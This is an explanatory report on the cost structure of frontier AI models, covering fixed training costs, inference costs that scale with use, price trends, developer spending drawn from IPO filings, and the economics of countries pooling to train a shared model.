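# The cost structure of frontier AI: fixed training costs, user-scaled inference costs, and who can reach the frontier

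## Which costs of an AI model are fixed, and which grow with use?

The cost of a frontier AI model divides into the cost of making it and the cost of running it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, able to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Its developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, pays for an enormous amount of computation before anyone can use the model. Each answer then takes a little more computation, which someone also has to pay for. The relative size of these two costs, and what makes each one grow, affect how many companies can stay in the business and whether smaller countries could afford to join it.

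### How developers make and run a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training is the computation that sets these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the work into stages. First, developers and data workers collect text, images and other material, then clean and filter it. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (GPUs or TPUs). It produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

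In post-training, developers refine the base model by training it further on chosen examples of good work, or by scoring its outputs and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The second method is called reinforcement learning. Developers alternate between tuning and testing until they are satisfied with the results. The final training run is the computation that produces the released model. A developer's research compute consists of this run plus the computation used for experiments, artificially generated data and models that are never released.

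When a developer releases a model, it either keeps the weights and lets customers send requests over the internet, or publishes the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. For each request, the chips pass the input through the weights and produce the answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, sometimes with punctuation, and developers commonly charge by the million tokens. Inference doesn't change the weights, so a developer can run as many copies of the model as it has chips for. The developer's own staff use some of those copies.

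### Units of compute

"Compute" means computing capacity or computing work. Work is measured in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. *Estimation*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOPs. Capacity is usually measured against Nvidia's H100 chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists the chip's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI.

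As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer rents 100,000 H100s for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour and runs them at 40% of their peak speed. The run performs about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, takes 216 million chip-hours and costs $432 million.

Developers use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI put the world's total above 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

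The measure captures arithmetic, but the speed of inference often depends on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. For that reason, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) prices inference in dollars per petabyte moved. A count of chips in use also doesn't show who owns them. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies.

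### Fixed, variable and sunk costs

OpenStax's textbook chapter *7.3 Costs in the Short Run* explains fixed and variable costs with a barber shop. The shop pays $160 a day for its space and equipment however many haircuts it gives, so that is a fixed cost. Each barber costs another $80 a day, and more haircuts take more barbers, so wages are a variable cost. Two barbers give 40 haircuts for $320 in all, an average cost of $8 each. A third barber adds 20 haircuts for $80, so the marginal cost, the cost of one more haircut, is $4. OpenStax counts research and development as a fixed cost, and training a model belongs in the same category.

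A sunk cost is money that the firm cannot recover if it abandons the project. Many fixed costs are sunk, but not all are. A developer cannot recover what it spent on electricity for a failed training run, but it can reuse or resell the chips. OpenStax repeats the standard advice to ignore sunk costs when deciding what to do next. A developer with a finished model is therefore better off selling at any price above marginal cost than leaving the model idle, even if that price will never cover the cost of training.

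Write F for the fixed cost of training, q for the quantity of use and c for the cost of serving one unit of it. Then:

total cost = F + c × q

average cost = F/q + c

As use grows, F/q shrinks towards zero and the average cost falls towards c. It never falls below c, however many users there are.

In another example with invented numbers, two developers each spend $1 billion on training and $50 a year to serve each user.

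| | Few users | Many users |
|---|---|---|
| Users served for a year | 1 million | 100 million |
| Training, F | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Inference, c × q | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Total cost | $1.05 billion | $6 billion |
| Average cost per user | $1,050 | $60 |
| Marginal cost per user | $50 | $50 |

If both charge $70 a year, each user contributes $20 towards the cost of training. The small developer recovers $20 million of its $1 billion training cost, and the large one recovers $2 billion. The break-even point is 50 million users. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economic model of automation, centers on the same condition: a supplier trains a model only if the margin on each unit of use, multiplied by the use it expects over the model's life (with later years discounted), at least covers the cost of training.

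The savings from adding users shrink as a developer grows, though. At 100 million users, the large developer already spends five dollars on inference for every dollar on training, and doubling its users again would only lower the average cost from $60 to $55.

### The book and its copies

Publishers have had this cost pattern for centuries. The National Academies Press primer *Information Economics* uses the industry's term, "first-copy costs", for everything a publisher spends before the first copy exists. Those costs don't depend on how many people read the book, while the costs of printing and delivering it grow roughly in proportion to the number of readers.

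An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training an AI model to writing a book, and inference to printing copies. Training is a large, concentrated effort that costs hundreds of millions of dollars for today's leading models, however many people eventually use them. The cost of inference rises with the number of users, and each country needs capacity in proportion to its own use. The essay draws on a memo by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which makes the same distinction and bases a policy on it. Countries outside the United States and China could split the cost of training a frontier model that none of them could afford alone. Each would then pay to run the model on its own chips, for its own citizens and companies.

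With the invented numbers, ten countries with 10 million users each, working separately, would each pay $1 billion for training and $500 million for inference, or $1.5 billion in total. If they pooled, they would train one model instead of ten, and each would pay $600 million. The group would save $9 billion, all of it from paying F once instead of ten times. Each member would still pay $500 million for inference, five times its share of the training cost. Abecassis and colleagues concentrate on training and leave inference infrastructure aside. That is reasonable for a memo about pooling, but with numbers like these it omits most of what members would pay.

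The cost of running an AI model grows with use, so print is a better comparison than software. The economist Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, treated a constant fixed cost with zero marginal cost as the normal case for information goods, since another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make. A model's weights are also cheap to copy, but every answer the model produces occupies chips and uses electricity. The comparison with print is imperfect, because a publisher pays only once for each printed copy, however often the owner rereads it, while a model costs something each time it is used.

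### Three assumptions

The step from the book to the shared model depends on three unsafe assumptions: that a developer pays F once, that c × q follows the number of users closely, and that the two costs are independent.

A frontier model keeps its place only until someone releases a better one. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that staying competitive takes continuous research, with several training runs, experiments and failed approaches in each generation, and that a leading lab may take on more than one such project a year. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) therefore treats the fixed cost F as spending in each period in which a supplier is active. This cost is still fixed in the economist's sense, because it doesn't rise with use, but a coalition would have to keep paying it. In the invented example, five years of yearly models would cost $5 billion, before counting any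 of the research behind them. Reed reports that Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, has costed a coalition of allied democracies at something like $500 billion over four years, far more than the price of any single training run. Developers can reduce the expense somewhat by further tuning a released model instead of repeating all of pre-training.

Inference costs track the number of users less closely than the printing comparison implies. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), a study of how AI suppliers set their prices, assumes for simplicity that each customer query takes exactly one unit of inference, but real requests vary enormously. "Reasoning" models need more compute per request because they produce long intermediate working before they answer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if a model's performance depends on heavy inference, the same stock of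 chips can run fewer copies of it at once. Agents, which are models set up to pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser, can use even more compute. If a tenth of the users in the example switched to agents that consume twenty times the ordinary amount, the average cost of serving a user would rise from $50 to $145, with no new users.

Capacity also complicates c, because countries buy chips in large batches ahead of demand. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* separates the full cost of inference, which includes a share of the hardware's purchase price, from the marginal cost, which excludes it once the money is spent. A country with idle chips can serve another million users for little more than the price of the electricity, but one whose chips are all busy has to buy more first. The $50 in the example is a full cost, and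 it holds only while the chips stay well used.

Training and inference costs are not independent, because developers can trade one against the other. They can spend more on training so that a smaller, cheaper model performs as well as a larger one, or spend less on training and let the model work longer on each answer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, written when OpenAI's models produced about 100 billion tokens a day, concludes that a lab that can make this trade freely should spend comparable amounts on training and inference. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* adds that better training raises the value of every later unit of inference. With twice the compute, a developer can run twice as many copies of a model that is also more efficient, so output more than doubles as long as prices hold steady.

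Some of a developer's inference is also a training cost. Labs run models at length on difficult tasks and then train on the results, so the cost of those runs belongs in the fixed cost, F.

Countries sharing a model can therefore choose the size of F. Suppose another $500 million of training would cut the cost of serving a user from $50 to $40 a year. A single country with 10 million users would save $100 million a year, too little to justify the expense if the model lasts only a year. Ten such countries would together save $1 billion, enough to justify it. But if one member has 50 million users and another has 2 million, the first saves $500 million and the second $20 million, and they will not easily agree on how much to train or who should pay.

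## How much must be spent before a frontier model has any users?

Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei told Bloomberg in June 2026 that training frontier models carries a "really big" upfront cost, according to R&D World. The size of that cost depends on whether one counts a single final training run, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars, or the research programme behind it, which costs billions a year. People often quote the cost of the final run when they mean the cost of the programme.

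### The price of a final training run

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so outsiders estimate it from the chips. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts only the value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity, because the cluster still has value when training ends.

The calculation begins with the purchase price of a chip, including its share of the server and the network. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar. Cottier and colleagues set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip worth about 72% of its price after twelve months. For the length of a training run, a straight line is close enough:

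hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

For illustration, suppose a chip costs $30,000, including its server and networking. Its value falls at a yearly rate of 0.32 (0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10), so with 8,760 hours in a year, each hour of training uses up about $1.10 of that value. If the run starts a year after the purchase, the figure is about $0.80. Electricity made up only 9% of the total on average, compared with 44% for the chips, 29% for the rest of the servers and 17% for the network connecting them.

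By this method, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million.

A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by the public price of renting the same chip from a cloud company, and gives results about twice as high on average. The rental price covers the cloud company's buildings, staff, idle hours and profit, which depreciation does not. Cottier and colleagues expect the rental method to overstate the cost of frontier models, because their developers usually own the chips or negotiate private rates. This objection is stronger for Google, which builds its own data centres, than for OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly rent. Even at a discount, those two still pay the cloud company's profit margin, so their true cost probably lies between the two estimates.

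Both methods also fail to show how much money someone has to raise at the start. OpenAI's run used up $40 million of hardware value and electricity, but the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. The sums have since grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate it. A developer that rents doesn't have to raise that capital, but the cloud company does, and it will want some assurance of being paid.

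The researchers' summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), covers 45 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. The cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Extending that trend from GPT-4 put the cost of a run at about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected this sooner, saying in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

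Estimates for later models fall below this trend. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. The highest cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars at 2023 prices. A tenfold rise from GPT-4's $40 million gives $400 million, whereas growth of 2.4 times a year would have given about $740 million by July 2026. The implied rate is closer to a doubling each year. Actual growth may be faster, because the database has cost estimates for only some models and could easily be missing a more expensive run.

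### From FLOP to dollars

Analysts often know roughly how much arithmetic a run took but not how many chips it used or for how long. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, convert one into the other with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is in FLOP per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training. They also assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, which is the speed of the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

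A hypothetical model might need 10^26 FLOP to train. At 25% utilisation, one chip performs about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour, so the training run would take about 112 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $225 million.

The same run costs $120 million with the most favourable values in the assumed ranges (35% and $1.50) and about $560 million with the least favourable (15% and $3.00). Cost estimates can therefore differ almost fivefold even when they assume the same amount of arithmetic. If the developer trains in 8-bit precision, for which Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 1,513 trillion operations a second, the central estimate falls from $225 million to $147 million.

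Reinforcement learning raises the cost of each operation, because the model has to produce long answers before the developer can score them, and chips run far below their peak speed while it does so. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 5%, which is in both ranges, each operation costs five times as much as at 25%. If a fifth of the invented model's arithmetic were reinforcement learning, that fifth would cost $225 million and the other four fifths $180 million. So a FLOP count alone is a poor guide to the cost of a model that had a lot of reinforcement learning.

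### How much of the research compute the final run uses

Companies seldom say how much of their research compute goes to final training runs rather than to the work before them. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu compared their figures with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

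| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

For the two Chinese companies, the total comes from the listing documents and the share is an estimate. Denain and Wu took the training compute of each released model from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the formula above. Developers spend the money before a release, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models that came out one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing utilisation and price at random from plausible ranges. In each draw, they applied the same two values to every model because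 they reasoned that both reflect market conditions. An error in either value therefore shifts the cost estimates for all of a company's models in the same direction and doesn't average out.

The results are rough. A video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for much of MiniMax's final-run cost, and Denain and Wu can place its cost only between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low, because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the research behind them in total spending. Z.ai's total covers only what it paid to outside compute suppliers, so including any research on its own machines would lower its final-run share. The differences between the three companies may mean little, but it would take a much larger error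 to make final runs the bigger part of spending at any of them.

These are also shares of spending. Final runs would account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments leave chips idle while researchers fix failed jobs or decide what to try next, whereas a final run keeps them busy. If final runs take 10% of the spending at 30% utilisation, and everything else runs at 15%, the final runs perform about 18% of the FLOP.

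Cottier and colleagues earlier estimated that developing a model takes only 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. Denain and Wu's shares imply a multiple between 4 and 10. The older estimate covers the work behind one model and draws on projects such as GPT-3, from 2020. The newer one covers everything a company's researchers ran over a year, including basic research and failed projects. The newer estimate is more relevant to a developer that intends to stay in business, although a company that copies from the leaders may be able to skip some of the exploration.

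### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known training cost comes from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, the company said training took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure excludes the further training needed to turn V3 into R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous a month later, though many readers took it for the cost of R1.

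The sum covers one model's pre-training, an extension to handle longer inputs, and post-training. DeepSeek said in the same report that it left out earlier research and experiments. If the final run took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies above, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million. This is only an illustration, because those shares cover a year of releases and DeepSeek was also developing other models.

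The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. At a hypothetical price of $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $61 million, eleven times the quoted figure.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million is more fairly compared with the cost of GPT-4's final run, not with the billions in an American company's accounts. GPT-4's final run would have cost roughly $80 million at rental prices if the average gap between the two methods applied to it. DeepSeek's run, 21 months later, cost about a fourteenth of that. The saving on the final run was large, but starting a company like DeepSeek cost more than $6 million.

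### Staff, data and abandoned projects

Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs for four models, from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra. They counted the contributors named in each paper, assumed how much time each spent on the model, and multiplied by typical industry pay, which had a median of $330,000 a year including shares. Research staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a model, or roughly a fifth to a third if shares are excluded. The highest figure, for Gemini Ultra, is probably too high, because Google listed 941 contributors and many of them may have done very little.

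More recent figures come from company accounts, which Epoch AI used to break down the expenses of MiniMax for the first nine months of 2025 and of Z.ai for the first half of that year. Staff accounted for 15% of expenses at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai, while research compute accounted for 45% and 59%. The staff figures include everyone on the payroll, salespeople as well as researchers.

For Anthropic, Epoch AI had to rely on press reports, which implied that the company spent $2.9 billion in 2025 on everything apart from compute, including staff. The prospectus that Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026 suggests a higher figure. According to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, it shows $7.33 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure in 2025 and an operating loss above $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6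 billion. Total expenses therefore exceeded $12.5 billion, including more than $5 billion for things other than compute.

Spending on compute has since grown much faster than payroll. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. If each employee cost $1 million a year, three times the median that Cottier and colleagues used, payroll would total $5.3 billion a year. By then, the company was spending on compute at an annual rate of close to $40 billion.

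Some work that people used to do is now a compute expense, too. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, which are programs that write and test software. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of this use, at the prices an outside customer would pay, was doubling roughly every month in October 2026. That rate can't last long, since a year of monthly doublings is a 4,096-fold increase. But this use adds to the inference that belongs in the fixed cost.

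Data is the least documented cost. Cottier and colleagues leave out the cost of acquiring it. The only data cost Denain and Wu include is the compute used to generate synthetic data, so their totals exclude payments to publishers and to the people who write and grade examples.

Abandoned projects are easier to trace, at least in outline. Research compute already includes failed runs and unreleased models, but a company can also build a product and then drop it. Revenue from the models it keeps has to cover all of these costs. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). About $19 billion of this went on research and development, including staff, according to a Chinese news report on the audited figures (财联社, 2026, *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*). OpenAI later shelved several expensive side projects,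 including the video generator Sora, according to the same report.

### Paying again every year

Developers pay the fixed cost again for each new model, and in 2026 Anthropic released two successors to Fable 5 within about five months. It launched Fable 5 around June, judging by the dates of two polls in which Epoch AI looked for signs of the model's effect on cyber incidents. Fable 5.1 came next, and *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, describes it as a model for demanding, long-running projects. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that researchers had published tests of Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November.

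Companies often buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new releases change which model is best for each task, according to Sacra. The sooner customers leave a model, the harder it is to recover the cost of training it. The hypothetical developer in the previous section spent $1 billion on training and made $20 a year on each user, so it needed 50 million users to break even within a year. If its customers leave for a better model after three months, it makes only $5 on each and needs 200 million.

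Release dates exaggerate the problem, because version 5.2 may be just a further tuning of the base model behind 5.1. A developer's annual research spending is a safer measure than the number of models it releases.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Since more than half of the $8.9 billion went to research and development, Anthropic was spending at least $9 billion a year on it. Total spending on compute and infrastructure then rose to $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, though Anthropic blamed its thinner margin that quarter mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. $10 billion a year is therefore a rough but cautious estimate of what one leading developer spends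 on research compute.

It is harder to say how fast this spending will grow, because the available growth rates measure slightly different things. The two lower rates in the table below are for the cost of a single final training run, and the two higher ones are for a company's total compute spending, including serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that this total is tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. Each row starts from $10 billion this year.

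| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Cost in two years | Cost in three years | Total for all four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | Most expensive final run, 2023 to 2026 | $40 billion | $80 billion | $150 billion |
| 2.4 times | Final runs of 45 models since 2016 | $58 billion | $138 billion | $230 billion |
| 3 times | OpenAI's compute spending | $90 billion | $270 billion | $400 billion |
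| 4 times | Anthropic's compute spending | $160 billion | $640 billion | $850 billion |

The bottom row is hard to believe, because one company's research would need nearly two thirds as much money as the whole industry's capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI estimates is approaching $1 trillion a year. Chip supply will also hold developers back. Epoch AI found that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so a developer whose computing power grows faster than that has to take a larger share of the world's chips each year. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's own capacity to grow at about the same rate until 2027.

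Spending can grow more slowly than capacity. If chips keep getting cheaper at the pace that Cottier and colleagues assumed, increasing capacity 2.5 times a year would take about 1.8 times as much money each year. At that rate, the slowest considered here, the $10 billion would become $33 billion in two years and $59 billion in three.

Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its costs will rise and its losses will continue, as Nolan reported. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company as also arguing that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to take over AI development. If Anthropic believes this, it will not cut its research budget to make a profit on its current model.

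Growth at these rates also limits what a newcomer can achieve by saving. When a cost at least doubles each year, the latest year's bill is larger than all the earlier ones in the series combined. In the 2.4-times row, the first three years cost $92 billion in total and the fourth costs $138 billion. If a government set aside $10 billion a year, based on what a leading developer spends today, that year's $10 billion would cover between a sixth of the fourth year's cost, on the slowest growth path, and a fourteenth, if the 2.4-times trend held.

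## What does serving users cost, and how closely does the cost follow their number?

After training a model, a developer still needs chips to run it. The cost of an answer depends on its length and on how many other people are using the same chips at that moment. Over a longer period, most of the cost comes from contracts the developer signed before it knew how many users it would have.

### What happens during one request

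Suppose someone pastes a 10,000-token document into a chatbot and asks for a 500-token summary. The chips first process the prompt, a stage called prefill. All 10,000 tokens are available from the start, so the chips can work on many of them at once, and their arithmetic speed limits how fast they finish. Each token takes roughly two operations per weight, so a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^15 operations to process the prompt. A server with eight H100s, running at half its peak 8-bit speed, would finish in a quarter of a second.

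The summary takes longer, because the model produces it one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips fetch the weights from memory again, which is 100 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Eight H100s can read perhaps 25 terabytes a second in practice, so each pass over the weights takes about 4 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.025 milliseconds, so with a single user, the circuits that do the arithmetic would be idle more than 99% of the time.

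The chips also keep intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far in a key-value cache, so they don't have to recompute the whole conversation at each step. If the cache takes up 100 kilobytes per token in the invented model, the 10,000-token document occupies 1 gigabyte until the answer is complete, and the chips must read that gigabyte again for each new token.

### Why full batches are cheaper

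Providers avoid most of this waste by batching, or generating answers for many users at the same time. The chips fetch the weights once and use them to produce the next token of every answer in the batch. They still have to fetch each user's stored context separately, though, because each conversation is different. If every user has 1 gigabyte of context, one step takes 4 milliseconds to fetch the weights plus 0.04 milliseconds per user to fetch the contexts.

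At $2 per chip-hour, the server costs $16 an hour. Dividing that by the number of tokens it produces gives:

cost per million tokens = $17.78 ÷ B + $0.18

This has the same form as the average cost of a model, F/q + c, because the whole batch shares the cost of fetching the weights and each user adds the cost of reading one more context.

| Answers in progress | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
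|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 248 | 248 | $17.96 |
| 10 | 227 | 2,270 | $1.96 |
| 100 | 125 | 12,500 | $0.36 |
| 400 | 50 | 20,000 | $0.22 |

Real costs would be higher, because the calculation leaves out prefill and the time chips spend exchanging data. Bigger batches slow down each answer, so a provider that promises fast responses must run smaller batches and charge more. Increasing the batch from one answer to 100 cuts the cost about fiftyfold, while going from 100 to 400 cuts it by only another 38%.

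A provider with few users can't fill the batches but still has to rent the whole server, which costs $11,680 a month. If it has 1,000 customers who each generate a million tokens a month, it pays $11.68 per customer. With 40,000 such customers who spread their use evenly over the day, it pays 29 cents per customer, and with 400,000 it needs ten servers and still pays 29 cents. For a model of this size, being small no longer raises the cost per customer once a provider can keep a few servers busy, and a national service with millions of users would be far past that point.

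Larger models need more users to run efficiently. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of token prices, points out that DeepSeek's V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, which cuts the arithmetic per token about 18-fold. But different tokens need different weights, so a busy provider has to keep all 671 billion in memory and read most of them at each step. It needs roughly 18 times as many answers in progress before each weight it reads is used for as many tokens as in a model that uses all its weights for every token. Providers therefore spread such models over dozens or even hundreds of chips, which only a large service can keep busy.

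The cost per token also depends on the length of each conversation. If each user of the invented model had 100,000 tokens of context instead of 10,000, each conversation would take up 10 gigabytes, and the server's 640 gigabytes of memory would have room for only 54 of them beside the weights. The cost would be $2.11 per million tokens, nearly ten times the cost with 400 short conversations. Two customers who receive the same number of tokens can therefore cost very different amounts to serve.

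### Are prices falling or rising?

The price of getting an answer of the same quality as last year's is falling quickly, although the price of getting the best answer available is rising. Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates a factor of only 5 to 10 a year.

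They used three tests: GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; a set of mock problems from a mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix faults in real software. To calculate the cost of running a whole test, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, taken from archived web pages. They then fitted an equation relating the logarithm of this cost to the model's score and the date. The coefficient on the date shows how fast the cost falls when the score stays the same.

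The main estimate covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, because a sensible buyer would ignore the rest. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, costs fell roughly half as fast. They had 138 prices for 93 models on the science questions but only 21 prices for 19 models on the software test, so the software result is much less certain.

Counting the cost of the whole test explains part of the gap between the two estimates. A newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens to reach the same score, which a price per token misses. Gundlach and colleagues also used prices from April 2024 to November 2025, which leaves out the earliest and perhaps fastest price cuts, as well as every model released in the past year. How fast prices fall also depends heavily on the level of performance. On the science questions, the price fell by a factor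 of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models, compared with 1.7 for the lowest.

Prices can fall because profit margins shrink, even if the provider's costs don't change. To reduce this problem, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After adjusting for the falling price of hardware, they found that prices still fell by a factor of about three each year. They attribute this remaining decline to better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

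By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the best-performing models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models grew and worked longer on each question. On the science questions, about half of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending. Growth at the upper end of that range can't last long, since it would multiply the cost nearly 6,000 times in three years. Few customers need record performance on every question, so this trend reflects the cost of staying at the frontier more than the cost of an average request.

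An example with invented prices shows how the trends fit together. Last year, the best model answered a question with 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, which cost 1 cent. This year, the best model's price is $2 per million, but it uses 25,000 tokens to give a better answer, which costs 5 cents. A smaller new model matches last year's answer with 1,000 tokens at $1 per million, for a tenth of a cent. The best model's price per token has fallen fivefold, but the best answer costs five times as much, while an answer as good as last year's costs a tenth as much.

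Du's data, which run into 2026, also show cheap models getting cheaper while expensive ones hold their price. Among models priced below 50 cents per million input tokens, the price halved about every 1.1 years. Among those priced above $5, Du found almost no steady decline. But Du grouped the models by price, so a model whose price fell below $5 would have left the expensive group. Some of the apparent stability therefore comes from the method. Even for the cheap models, the trend fits the data only loosely.

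Anthropic's accounts are a better guide to what customers at the frontier pay. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is about 3.4% of what its revenue would otherwise have been. At the rates that Gundlach and colleagues found, the price of a fixed level of performance would fall by 33% to 44% in a quarter. Anthropic's customers seem to be benefiting more from better models for their money than from smaller bills.

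### How agents multiply the tokens per task

An agent calls the model many times to complete one task. Suppose it takes 50 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens of files, search results and working to the context. By the last step, the context has reached 100,000 tokens. If the provider reprocessed the whole context at every step, it would process 2.55 million tokens, 1,275 times as many as for a single question with a 2,000-token prompt. If it stored the context between steps, it would process only 100,000, or 50 times as many. But the stored context takes up memory while the agent waits for a web page to load or a program to run, which leaves less room for other users.

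Growth in spending per customer indirectly measures this effect. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which means that its customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Its quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. If the retention figure is typical of the whole business, roughly three quarters of Anthropic's revenue came from customers it already had a year earlier, and a forecast based only on the number of users would have missed most of the growth.

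### What Anthropic pays to serve its customers

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to its S-1 prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). About a quarter of that spending, $2.4 billion, went to serving customers, up 135% from a year earlier (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

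The cost of serving customers therefore rose about 2.4 times while revenue rose 14 times. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue, down from about 88 cents a year earlier. Cheaper tokens, fuller batches and a shift towards customers who pay more could each explain part of the drop, but the revenue and cost figures alone don't show how much each contributed. If the company records the cost of free users elsewhere, such as under marketing, the true figure is higher than 15 cents.

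This split is between serving customers and research, and research includes inference as well as training. The $2.4 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of what customers' use costs, but it understates how much inference Anthropic runs.

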